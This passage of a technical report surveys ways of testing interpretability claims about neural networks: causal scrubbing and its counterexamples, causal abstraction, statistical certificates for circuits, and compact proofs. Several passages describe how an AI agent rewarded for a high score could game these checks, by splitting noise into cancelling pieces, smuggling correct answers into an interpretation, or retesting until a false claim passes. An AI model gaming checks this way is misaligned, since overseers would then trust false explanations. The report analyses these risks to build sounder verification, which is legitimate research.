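The team turned the standard account into three claims and tested each separately. The claim about values recovered 90 per cent of the difference, the claim about keys 79 per cent and the claim about queries 51 per cent. Tested together, the three claims recovered only 35 per cent.

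The team then made repairs and checked the combined score after each one.

- The first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes how the model represents it. Allowing for their average attention raised the score to 62 per cent.
- Letting the induction heads compare the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76 per cent.
- Some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. With these heads and the previous-token head left untouched for the queries and keys, the score was 91 per cent, but the hypothesis then claimed less about how they worked.
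- A more specific version treated the heads that look for copies as if they attended only to the current token. It scored 86 per cent.
- Separating typical from atypical contexts for the previous-token head, such as after "a" or a quotation mark, brought the score back up to 89 per cent.

The study is the best evidence that a formal mechanism claim can fail a test. The standard account of induction heads was plausible and widely known, but a program showed that it missed most of what these heads did in this model. Some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads had guessed roughly how low the score would be.

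### Limits that the team listed

Some of the limits come from which swaps the algorithm can make. It swaps activations only between inputs on which the interpretation has exactly the same value, so it won't replace a quantity of 0.50 with one of 0.51 even if the hypothesis implies that the difference is tiny. It can also swap only between inputs in the dataset. If a feature depends on a particular first name appearing at three exact positions, the dataset probably contains just one such text, so the algorithm has no other text to swap with.

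If two features always occur together in the dataset, they sort the inputs into the same groups, so the method cannot determine which of them a component detects. Chan and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with the parentheses. Many features help separate balanced sequences from unbalanced ones, so a slightly wrong feature still scores well.

A false hypothesis can also score well because scrubbing removes something that was hurting the network. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the score of a word, a second component subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 3. A researcher whose hypothesis includes only the induction head would find that it accounts for the total of 10, and might never notice the other two contributions.

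The last row of the three-bit table shows the same problem in a different form. Replacing $0.1\,c$ with $0.05\,c + 0.05\,c$ leaves the value unchanged, but it lets the algorithm draw the two halves from different inputs. Their noise then partly cancels, and the loss falls to 0.00375. This reduction could hide a small mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis.

The most extreme example is a guessing game. A network receives a whole number and the word EASY or HARD, and must output either the last bit of a scrambled version of the number or "I don't know". On EASY questions, a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one scores −1. On HARD questions, a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one scores −20. "I don't know" always scores 0. A network that cannot unscramble numbers should guess on EASY questions and answer "I don't know" on HARD ones, which scores 0.25 points on average.

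Now take the false hypothesis that the network outputs its guess on EASY questions and the correct answer on HARD ones. To scrub a HARD question whose answer is 1, the algorithm draws any input on which the interpretation also gives 1. Half of these are HARD questions, on which the network abstains, and half are EASY questions on which it guessed 1. Because the correct answers determine which inputs are drawn, the scrubbed network gets half of the HARD questions right, and its average rises to 2.625 points, more than ten times the real network's average.

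A recipient who rejected any score far above 100 per cent would catch this trick, unless the hypothesis also left out something important and the two errors roughly cancelled.

The proposed remedy is to let an adversary add detail to a hypothesis. If adding a true detail changes the metric a lot, the hypothesis was leaving out something that mattered. The adversary could require the two halves of $0.1\,c$ to come from the same input, which would restore the loss of 0.005. It could also require the four parts at each position in the parentheses study to come from the same sequence, which would bring the score back to 77 per cent. But the adversary may want to rearrange the network's calculation in a way that cannot be combined with the original graph. Chan and colleagues report that the Alignment Research Center, where much of the idea came from, had worked on basically the same problem without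 solving it.

### Causal abstraction

A group at Stanford developed a related approach called causal abstraction, which tests an interpretation by interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, then makes the matching change in the interpretation. If the interpretation is right, it should give the same answer as the network. The proportion of tests in which they agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

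One interpretation of the three-bit network is that the answer is $a \wedge b$ and $c$ does nothing. If we start from (1, 1, 0) and swap in the first node's activation from (0, 1, 1), which is 0, the network outputs 0. In the interpretation, $a \wedge b$ changes to 0, so it also outputs 0. If we start from (1, 1, 1) and make the same swap, the network outputs 0.1 and the interpretation still outputs 0. These outputs disagree unless the researcher counts every output below one half as 0. So causal abstraction rejects "$c$ is ignored" if outputs have to match exactly, while causal scrubbing accepts it.

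The two methods disagree even after rounding. One false interpretation is that the answer is 1 only when all three bits are 1. One node of this interpretation stands for "$a$ and $b$", another for $c$, and both feed directly into the last node. Causal scrubbing swaps the first activation only for one with the same $a \wedge b$, and the second for one with the same $c$. The loss stays at 0.005 and the false interpretation scores 100 per cent, because the algorithm never uses the answer that the interpretation predicts. An interchange intervention would expose the error. If we start from (1, 1, 1) and swap in the activation for $c = 0$, the interpretation's answer changes to 0, but the network outputs 0.9, which rounds to 1.

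Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour intact, whereas causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change it in a predictable way. Erik Jenner, who compared the methods in a comment on Redwood Research's post, later came to see this difference as more important than he had first thought. A reader suggested adding such swaps to causal scrubbing, but one of its authors replied that they might push the network into states it never normally reaches, so that a correct hypothesis could fail. Causal scrubbing does, however, unfold the network into a tree, so it can test separate claims about separate uses of one activation, which causal abstraction does not do.

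Causal abstraction also requires more of the person who makes the claim. They have to provide a rule that translates activations into the interpretation's values, such as 0.9 into 1 and 0 into 0, and the interpretation has to predict an answer. The Stanford article *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that both methods require researchers to choose which hypotheses to test. If they choose badly, they may miss a real structure.

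*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to features spread over many overlapping activations. The researcher re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, swaps one coordinate and converts the result back. The paper also describes causal scrubbing and various other interpretability methods as special cases of the theory.

If an interpretation passes every interchange intervention over a finite domain, that is a mathematical fact. For the two-number network, there are about 17 million ways to pair one input with another, so a computer could test every swap of the head's activation. But most reported results are accuracies below 100 per cent on a sample, which are much harder to turn into a theorem.

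### What later critics made of the score

A few months after publication, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that he had been wrong to think he understood what the scores meant. A score of 95 per cent would have made him sympathetic to the view that an explanation was basically correct. The actual scores were much lower, and he could not tell whether the explanations were mostly right with minor gaps or too incomplete to be useful. He suggested judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the network, and using the score only to guide the search for explanations.

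In a later review, he still called the measure the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin". He thought its main contribution was negative, because it led the team to give up interpretability research. He said few others built on it, partly because it was annoying to implement and made people's explanations look bad. He also thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples. Another researcher replied that people had used the method on small networks with some success, including a test in which an earlier account of how a network does modular arithmetic held up well.

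The essay *interpretability science* makes a more statistical criticism, that a single average can hide effects that cancel out and is hard to interpret without a reference, such as how the score varies across other hypotheses. In the parentheses study, for example, a score of 88 per cent seemed respectable until the team found that a random replacement for the first-layer head scored 84 per cent.

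### How much of the claim became formal

Causal scrubbing substantially supports premise 3, that a mechanism claim can be stated exactly enough for a program to check it. The domain becomes a dataset, the behaviour becomes a function, and a phrase like "tests whether the counts are equal" becomes a short program that returns true or false for every input. Chan and colleagues found that they could express all the hypotheses they wanted to test in this form. Writing the hypotheses this way also made them settle details that an informal claim leaves open, such as whether two unimportant activations should come from the same input.

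Some parts of the claim stay informal. The map doesn't state how the network encodes a value, and a claim that part of the network "tests" something becomes a claim about which inputs are interchangeable. There is no agreed score above which a hypothesis counts as true. Researchers can test the weaker statement, but a pass then supports only that statement and not the one they had in mind.

To test the claim that the model plans ahead in the Flathead River example, someone would have to write a program that takes any prompt and returns the phrase the model is planning. They would also need many different prompts with the same planned phrase, because otherwise the algorithm would have nothing to swap.

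Premise 4, that an accepted check establishes the claim or bounds the chance of error, is a bigger problem. The checking program is small, but it is not sound. Redwood Research's outline takes about forty lines, although a real version also needs the software that runs the network. In the three-bit example, a false interpretation scores 100 per cent even though the scores are exact averages over all eight inputs and so have no sampling error. Larger studies have sampling error as well. The parentheses results use 2,000 scrubbed inputs for each hypothesis, and how much a finite sample can establish is a separate statistical question.

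A low score is more informative. If the loss rises sharply when the algorithm makes swaps the hypothesis permits, then on this domain the network depends on something the hypothesis leaves out. This refutes the exact hypothesis, though the claim could still be roughly right.

Chan and colleagues considered whether causal scrubbing could serve interpretability as Lean or Coq serves mathematics, and concluded that it could not. They suspect that no efficient program can reject every false explanation, because these explanations, unlike valid mathematical proofs, are arguments that later evidence can overturn.

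### Hypotheses written by machines

In 2022 Redwood Research already expected machines to propose hypotheses, either through automated search or by training models to write explanations that score highly and that people can understand. Some of the uses it intended did not require anyone to understand the explanation. ACDC, a method partly inspired by causal scrubbing, now automatically searches a network for the components that matter to a behaviour. One of its authors sees it mainly as a way to develop a hypothesis, which causal scrubbing can then test.

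Causal scrubbing would suit AI agents in one respect. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them, and in causal scrubbing the hypothesis determines the test. An agent would only have to supply the two graphs and the map, and the recipient could choose the dataset and run the algorithm.

However, the same arrangement would give an agent a score to raise. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher acting in good faith would never propose most of their counterexamples and that a reviewer would easily spot them. As with proof checkers, an agent rewarded for a high score has no reason to avoid them. It could split noise into pieces that cancel, or write an interpretation that covertly includes the right answers.

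## Statistical certificates: what a finite number of interventions can establish

A causal scrubbing score is an average over a random sample, and you can't tell from the score alone how often a false claim would score just as well. A statistical certificate is a rule for deciding from the results of random trials whether to assert a claim. The probability that the rule leads you to assert a false claim is at most $\alpha$, whatever the network's true mechanism is. Researchers usually set $\alpha$ to 0.05.

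A crude certificate could support the claim that an intervention on three particular attention heads succeeds on more than 90 per cent of prompts. We draw 29 prompts at random and assert the claim only if the intervention succeeds on all of them. If the claim is false, the chance of 29 successes is at most $0.9^{29}$, or about 0.047, so the rule is a certificate at level 0.05. It is a poor one, because an intervention that succeeds on 95 per cent of prompts would pass only 23 per cent of the time.

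Unlike a sound proof checker, this rule will occasionally accept a false claim, but its trials run on the network that people actually use, including its rounding errors.

A list of 29 successes is also weaker evidence than a solver's certificate, because it doesn't show whether the sender drew the prompts at random or threw away an earlier list with a failure in it. A recipient who distrusts the sender has to run the trials again.

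The chance that an accepted claim is false can be much higher than $\alpha$. Suppose an AI agent submits 1,000 claims, of which 900 are false, and each is tested at $\alpha = 0.05$. On average, up to 45 of the false claims will pass. If all 100 true claims also pass, nearly a third of the accepted claims could be false.

### The first tests of published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier research, two from networks compiled from known programs and four from trained models. The first test compared how often the circuit and the full model outperformed each other. The second checked whether the performance of the network without the circuit was still related to that of the original. The third looked for redundant connections.

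The compiled circuits fitted these ideals well. Of the four circuits from trained models, the one for induction passed two tests, the one for completing Python documentation passed one, and the others passed none. One that passed none was a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that finds the indirect object of a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of this circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. They could remove about half from a circuit that predicts a later year than the one in the prompt.

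A pass in the first two tests is weak evidence. Both assume that the circuit is ideal and fail it only if the data contradict this, so a test on five prompts would pass almost anything. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a flaw. A certificate instead starts by assuming that the claim is false. One of their more flexible tests does this too. It checks whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits of a chosen size, but passing it doesn't show that the circuit matches the network.

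### Circuits that change with the sample

These tests start from a given circuit. Most automatic methods find a circuit by estimating how much each connection matters on each prompt, averaging the estimates over a dataset, and keeping the connections with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much the resulting circuit depends on the dataset.

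The circuit a method finds depends a lot on which prompts are used. In one study, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average, even when the effect was calculated exactly. With a commonly used fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The whole method was then run on 100 new datasets, each drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed. On average, the connections that two resulting circuits shared were 56 per cent of all the connections in either, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The circuits varied more in a model with about a billion parameters than in GPT-2 small.

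Changing the settings could matter even more. In one case, a circuit overlapped by only 9 per cent with the typical circuit for the same task and model. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80 per cent. Their study covers one family of methods and three simple language tasks. It also counts every connection equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its other connections change.

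Other groups have tried to fix the problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares a new method with the standard one on smaller samples of 1,000 prompts, and the new method's circuits overlap at least as much. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 95 per cent between runs with different random seeds, for circuits that recognise kinds of images. However, a stable method could still return the same wrong circuit every time.

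A certificate doesn't require a stable search. If one run proposes heads A and B and the next proposes A and C, either pair can still be tested. But the instability undermines the claim that the search has found *the* circuit.

### The price of a claim

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out which claims a certificate can establish and how many trials it needs. Their answer depends on the information distance, which is the evidence that one trial gives, on average, against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out:

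$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the true mechanism, and $\theta'$ ranges over all mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each $a$ is a kind of experiment the researcher can run, $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on it, and $P^a$ gives the probabilities of its outcomes. KL is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under $\theta$ to its probability under $\theta'$. The researcher picks the mix of experiments that puts the closest alternative as far from $\theta$ as possible.

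If $D^*$ is zero, no certificate asserts the claim with probability above $\alpha$, however many trials it uses. If $D^*$ is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For a single set of heads with true success rate $p$ and a threshold of $\tau$, the nearest false alternative is a set that succeeds at exactly the rate $\tau$, so

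$$D^* = p\ln\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}.$$

Suppose $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so that $\ln(1/\alpha) = \ln 20 \approx 2.996$. If the true rate is 95 per cent, $D^*$ is 0.0514 − 0.0347 = 0.0167, and the minimum is 2.996/0.0167, or about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91 per cent, $D^*$ is 0.000573 and the minimum is about 5,200 trials. The second rate is five times closer to the threshold but needs about 29 times as many trials, because the minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. The rule with 29 prompts is consistent with these minimums because it usually fails to certify a true claim.

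The formula also shows why sampling is a bad way to establish that something always happens. Suppose the two-number network from the start of this report is right on all 4,096 inputs. The nearest false alternative fails on one of them, so $D^*$ is about 1/4,096 and the minimum is about 12,300 random trials. Trying every input once would take only 4,096. With $10^{47}$ possible prompts, establishing "always" by sampling would take about $3 \times 10^{47}$ trials.

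Whether $D^*$ is zero can depend on what the researcher can observe. He et al. constructed two tiny networks, one with loops and one without, whose output probabilities are identical when the response appears. Trials that record only the input and that output therefore cannot distinguish the networks, however many are run. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

### A test that can stop at any time

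Researchers often check the results while a test is running and stop once the results look good. This invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, which assumes a fixed number of trials, because each check gives a false claim another chance to appear true. A test based on betting avoids this problem.

Start with a stake of 1 and bet that the heads succeed 95 per cent of the time and not 90. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. Assert the claim when the stake reaches 20. If the true rate is exactly 90 per cent, the multiplier averages

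$$0.9 \times 1.056 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1,$$

so the stake has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however long the test runs and however often anyone looks. If the true rate is below 90 per cent, the chance is no higher.

If the true rate is 95 per cent, the stake typically grows by about 1.7 per cent per trial and reaches 20 after about 180 trials, close to the minimum. If the true rate is 91 per cent, the same bet loses money even though the claim is still true. A bet on 91 per cent would win, but nobody knows the rate in advance. He and colleagues therefore split the stake among bets on 95 per cent, 92.5 per cent, 91.25 per cent and so on, together with a bet spread over all rates. The total grows if any of these bets does well, though it takes some extra trials to reach 20.

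The general form of their test divides the probability of the observed results under a mixture of mechanisms by the highest probability of those results under any mechanism that contradicts the claim. The researcher asserts the claim when this ratio reaches $1/\alpha$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the average number of trials approaches the minimum, even if the researcher has to learn the best mix of experiments along the way.

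*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses related bets to put an error range around one given circuit's score. It also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If they sample a kind of intervention twice as often as it occurs in the original mix, each of its results gets half the weight, so the final score still describes that mix.

### Searching among many circuits

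An AI agent would rarely test just one set of heads. If it could start a fresh test after every failure, its chance of getting a false claim accepted within 14 attempts could be as high as 50%. A claim like "some set of at most three heads is enough" makes such repeated testing easy, because a model has a huge number of such sets.

He and colleagues split the stake again, now among the sets. The first set that the search proposes gets half, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, and the shares never add up to more than 1. The chance of asserting the claim falsely stays below $\alpha$, and the search can use any method and any data, as long as it does not see the prompts for future trials. The amount of extra evidence needed depends mainly on how early the search proposes a good set. If a good set comes first, its share of the stake has to grow by a factor of 40 instead of 20.

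People therefore don't have to trust the search, but the recipient still has to draw the prompts, because an agent that knew them in advance could choose heads that happen to work on those prompts.

### Equally accurate networks, different circuits

He and colleagues first tested the method on cases where they could calculate the right answers. They used interchange interventions, which replace head outputs with those from a second prompt. In the indirect-object task, the second prompt repeats "Mary" where the first repeats "John", so the right answer to the second prompt is "John". The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers "John" to "Mary". The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set for which the intervention succeeds more often than the threshold.

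The study compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that other researchers had trained from different random starting points. For each model, it tested every pair of heads on 2,048 prompt pairs, as well as all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads.

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Circuit size at 90% | Success rate of that circuit | Median trials to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
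| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 3 | 90.5% | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 2 | 96.3% | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 2 | 90.7% | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 2 | 97.5% | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 2 | 90.5% | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 2 | 95.6% | 656 |

Accuracy does not indicate circuit size, and the best pair of heads in GPT-2 small succeeds only 47 per cent of the time. The last two columns illustrate the inverse-square rule. Seeds 81 and 343 both have circuits of two heads, but certifying the second takes about 186 times as many interventions because its success rate is so close to the threshold. A threshold can also turn small changes in success rate into changes in circuit size. With the threshold at 95 per cent, the circuit size of seed 21 went from two to three and back to two in the second half of training, while the success rate of its best pair only moved between 93.7 and 96.3 per cent.

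The same thing happened in 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. All 30 learned to tell without error whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. The circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

These exact tables also show how often researchers would accept a false claim if they took the measured success rate at face value. For claims that were false by half a percentage point, they would do so 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted no false claims in 3,600 simulated audits of the six language models.

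### Audits with a price set in advance

No such tables exist for larger models. He and colleagues audited seven models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each: finding the indirect object, recalling a country's capital and answering a multiple-choice question. They followed the same steps for each of the 16 resulting combinations of model and task, but used smaller samples for the largest model.

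1. A search tried every head alone on 256 prompt pairs and then built promising sets from the 32 most influential.
2. A pilot measured how often the best sets succeeded on 4,000 more pairs.
3. They registered claims that some set of at most $k$ heads succeeds more often than a threshold, for thresholds from 50 to 98 per cent. The file also listed the candidate sets and a predicted range for the number of trials.
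4. They ran the certificates live, with a newly drawn prompt pair for each trial.
5. They measured how often each certified set succeeded on up to 20,000 further pairs.

They registered 224 claims and audited 223, because auditing the last would have exceeded its budget. They certified 220, after between 32 and 45,329 trials each, and all 220 sets also cleared their thresholds in the final measurement. The three they could not certify were for the smallest model at the 98 per cent threshold. Its best sets succeeded about 98.1 per cent of the time, too close to the threshold to certify within the budget of 200,000 trials.

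The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 196 of the 220 claims, or 89 per cent. The range was meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes, so the predictions were slightly cautious. The median audit used three times the theoretical minimum number of trials.

He and colleagues registered only claims that the pilot had already suggested were true, so the 220 successes out of 223 are less impressive than they sound. The live audits test the cost predictions well, but the evidence that certificates reject false claims comes from the proofs and simulations. The registration was also internal, and the file's digital fingerprint shows that nobody has altered it but not when it was written.

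Showing that no smaller circuit exists takes many more trials, because every smaller set has to be shown to fail. A head that never succeeds can be ruled out after two prompts, since a head with a 90 per cent success rate would fail both at most 1 per cent of the time. Ruling out every head individually took at most 2,560 trials per model, but ruling out every pair took between 110,000 and 330,000. The upper and lower bounds on circuit size matched in six of the 16 combinations, which established the exact size. The smallest circuit for recalling capitals had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three heads in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family, though all three models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

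### What is fixed beforehand, and what a person still reads

Each of these certificates depends on choices made before the first trial, including the distribution of prompts, the kind of intervention, the definition of success, the threshold and $\alpha$. Changing any of the first four changes the claim. In Asiaee's example, an intervention swaps each part of an explanation with a certain probability. A probability of 10 per cent tests the explanation under mild disturbances, and 50 per cent is a much harder test.

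A person therefore has to read the program that generates the prompts. The indirect-object prompts come from 12 templates and 149 first names, so a certificate for them doesn't cover other text, such as a novel. The interventions replace head outputs only at the last word or word fragment of the prompt, and the model processes everything earlier as usual. So a certificate for a pair of heads shows that the pair is enough to switch the answer at that point, but not that it can perform the whole task.

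Readers also need to check how an audit defines success. These audits count a prompt as solved if the model ranks the right answer above one particular wrong answer. By that measure, one model was 98.3 per cent accurate on the multiple-choice task, although the right answer was its most likely next word on only 7 per cent of prompts.

The audit of refusals shows most clearly that a true certificate can be uninformative. Earlier researchers had reported that many models refuse harmful requests because of a single direction in their activations. He and colleagues certified, with 120 to 200 trials per model, that five models refuse fewer than 10 per cent of harmful requests once one direction is removed. These models had refused between 65 and 91 per cent before the removal, and they refused at most 1.4 per cent afterwards. A sixth model received the same certificate after 120 trials, but it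 had refused only 6 per cent of the requests to begin with. As He and colleagues point out, the certificate reveals almost nothing about that model.

For claims about success rates, certificates provide the second half of premise 4, a check that bounds the chance of error. The bound depends on the sample being drawn at random, and it applies to each claim separately. The trusted base includes the prompt generator, the software that runs the network and the short program that tracks the stake.

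He and colleagues ran each live audit once. The models are public, and the team plans to release the code publicly when the paper is published, so other groups will be able to repeat the audits. Independent work already supports the general approach, though it doesn't repeat the audits of the larger models. The three heads the team found in GPT-2 small all belong to a circuit that another group had worked out by hand. Asiaee also certifies circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, but uses a different method to answer a different question, how faithful a given circuit is.

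## Proofs of a network's performance built from its mechanism

A proof that reasons from a network's weights can cover inputs that sampling leaves untested. Gross and colleagues constructed such proofs for small networks that find the largest of K numbers, a task they call Max-of-K. They reasoned that someone who understands how a network works should need fewer steps to prove that it performs well than to run it on every input. They call the results compact proofs.

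### A program that never overestimates

The theorem is a lower bound on a network's average score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,\big[\,f(l, M(t))\,\big] \;\ge\; b.$$

Here $M$ is the network, $t$ is an input, $l$ is the right answer and $D$ is the domain. The score $f$ is 1 if the network's answer is right and 0 if not. For Max-of-K, the domain contains every list of K whole numbers from 0 to 63, all equally likely, so $b = 0.95$ means the network is right on at least 95 per cent of the lists.

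The proof consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number $b$, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, $b$ is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Gonthier's proof of the four color theorem had a similar structure, since he proved a program correct once and then ran it on 633 configurations. The argument is short compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

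A program that always returns 0 as its lower bound on accuracy is sound, but the bound is vacuous because it holds for any network. Brute force runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. Running the network on half of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong proves a bound of about half the accuracy for half the work. A proof that uses the network's mechanism has to give a better bound than this for the same work.

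In Daniel Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross said that the first part of each proof was ordinary Python code and the second was still done with pen and paper, though a proof assistant could handle it. So no proof assistant's kernel has checked these proofs. The argument also does not account for rounding. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap but left that to later work.

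### Counting the cases

Given the list 5, 20, 47, 12, the network answers from the last position, so only the 12 affects the result through the head's query and the direct path to the output. The other numbers matter only through the attention they receive and what the head copies from them.

The network is right if every wrong answer scores lower than 47. For a given wrong answer, each number $n$ on the list pushes the comparison one way or the other by some amount $g(n)$, which already takes into account how much attention $n$ receives. The wrong answer loses if

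$$g(5) + g(20) + g(47) + g(12) < 0.$$

This sum is the average of two others:

$$g(5)+g(5)+g(47)+g(12) \quad\text{and}\quad g(20)+g(20)+g(47)+g(12).$$

If the network is right on the lists 5, 5, 47, 12 and 20, 20, 47, 12, both of these values are negative, so their average is too. The network must then be right on 5, 20, 47, 12, although nobody has run it on that list. The order of the numbers also has a small effect, so the proof assumes the least favourable order.

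The program therefore only has to consider lists made of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. With four numbers from 0 to 9, this leaves 760 cases instead of 10,000. With numbers from 0 to 63, it leaves 178,816 instead of 16,777,216. The reduction grows quickly with the length of the list. For 20 numbers, it leaves about 1.6 million cases instead of about $10^{36}$.

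Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64). For lists of four, it took about $2^{25}$ operations, compared with $2^{47}$ for brute force, and showed that the networks were right on at least 95.3 per cent of lists on average. This bound is a few percentage points below their true accuracy because, when one case fails, the proof has to count every list that depends on that case as wrong.

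The same method gave bounds of 94.1 per cent for lists of five, 91.4 per cent for ten and 88.4 per cent for twenty, in under two minutes. Brute force on lists of twenty would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues trained the 151 networks for lists of four from different random seeds, and trained further networks for lists of five, ten and twenty. They wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 variants that don't check every combination of three numbers. Some results for lists of four are below.

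| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Treats all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also treats attention as depending almost entirely on a number's size | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Does so without multiplying out the attention matrices | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The third proof relies on the head paying little attention to numbers well below the largest. It can therefore make one worst-case assumption about what the head copies from all of them, instead of calculating exactly what it copies from each.

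One trick uses knowledge of the network to tighten a bound without extra computation. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of $f(y) + g(y,z)$ but must examine the two terms separately to limit computation. Whatever $z$ is, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 10 when $y = 0$, and $f$ is 10 and $g$ is 0 when $y = 1$. The sum is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. If we know that $g$ hardly depends on $z$, we can move its average over $z$ for each $y$ into the first term, and the bound becomes 10. Without this trick, the third proof in the table establishes only 34.9 per cent.

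Gross and colleagues measured how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free numbers it has to look up through brute enumeration. A brute-force proof leaves about $2^{30}$, the cubic proof $2^{14}$, and the shorter proofs $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$. A proof can skip a case only if something about the network makes that case like another one, and identifying it means finding part of the mechanism. Gross told Filan that finding proofs of reasonable size is in some sense "understanding-complete".

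This partly answers Stewart and Cohen's complaint that the computer proof of the four color theorem explains nothing, but not Tymoczko's complaint that nobody can survey it. Stewart and Cohen's complaint does apply to a brute-force proof. But a much shorter proof of nearly the same bound has to use some regularity in the network, and a reader can identify it by looking at how the proof saves work. For example, one proof strategy replaced the direct path's contribution with its average over all possible last numbers. The bound barely changed, which suggests that this contribution hardly depends on the last number.

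The evidence that more faithful interpretations give tighter bounds is suggestive but not strong. In the family of proofs that showed this link most clearly, the faithfulness of one approximation accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bound between networks. Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding tended to give worse bounds, because a simpler description of a network usually omits something. Gross and colleagues also concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

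*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging interpretability research, credits the method with directly rewarding accuracy and simplicity. The method could therefore be useful for grading AI systems. Gross told Filan that one reason to want proofs was to give a powerful optimiser a target it could not satisfy by cheating. It is hard to know how far to trust a system's labels for thousands of neurons, but anyone can see how short a proof is and how tight a bound it gives.

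### Explanations as untrusted input

Two follow-up studies tried the method on other tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) examines networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so the networks have 14,400 possible inputs. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) had already studied such networks and reached different conclusions about how they work.

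Wu and colleagues wrote a checker that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them. The checker is sound, so a false explanation cannot inflate its bound on the network's performance.

1. The checker uses the explanation to build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation claims.
2. It works out by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
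3. It bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts an input as correct if the margin in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3.

If the idealised network scores the right answer 3 points above any other, and the difference between the idealised and real networks can reduce that lead by at most 2, the real network must also give the right answer. Under the explanation Wu and colleagues proposed, all inputs are equivalent by symmetry, so one run of the idealised network completes step 2 for all of them.

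Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the checker proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, taking 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. For about half, it proved nothing. Many of the networks in this second group departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as by lacking some of the neurons it required. A proof based on Stander and colleagues' explanation gave a vacuous bound for every network.

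A vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. The person who turns the explanation into a proof may have made an unnecessarily pessimistic assumption, and Stander and colleagues' observations about individual neurons were correct, though incomplete. A successful intervention is likewise only weak evidence for an explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. The two methods work best together, because a failed intervention can refute an explanation and a tight bound that takes little compute to check can confirm one.

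### Neurons as rectangles

The Max-of-K networks have no multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which in larger models sit between the attention layers. Each neuron in an MLP layer outputs $\max(0,z)$ for some sum $z$ of its inputs. Gross told Filan that such non-linear steps seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress.

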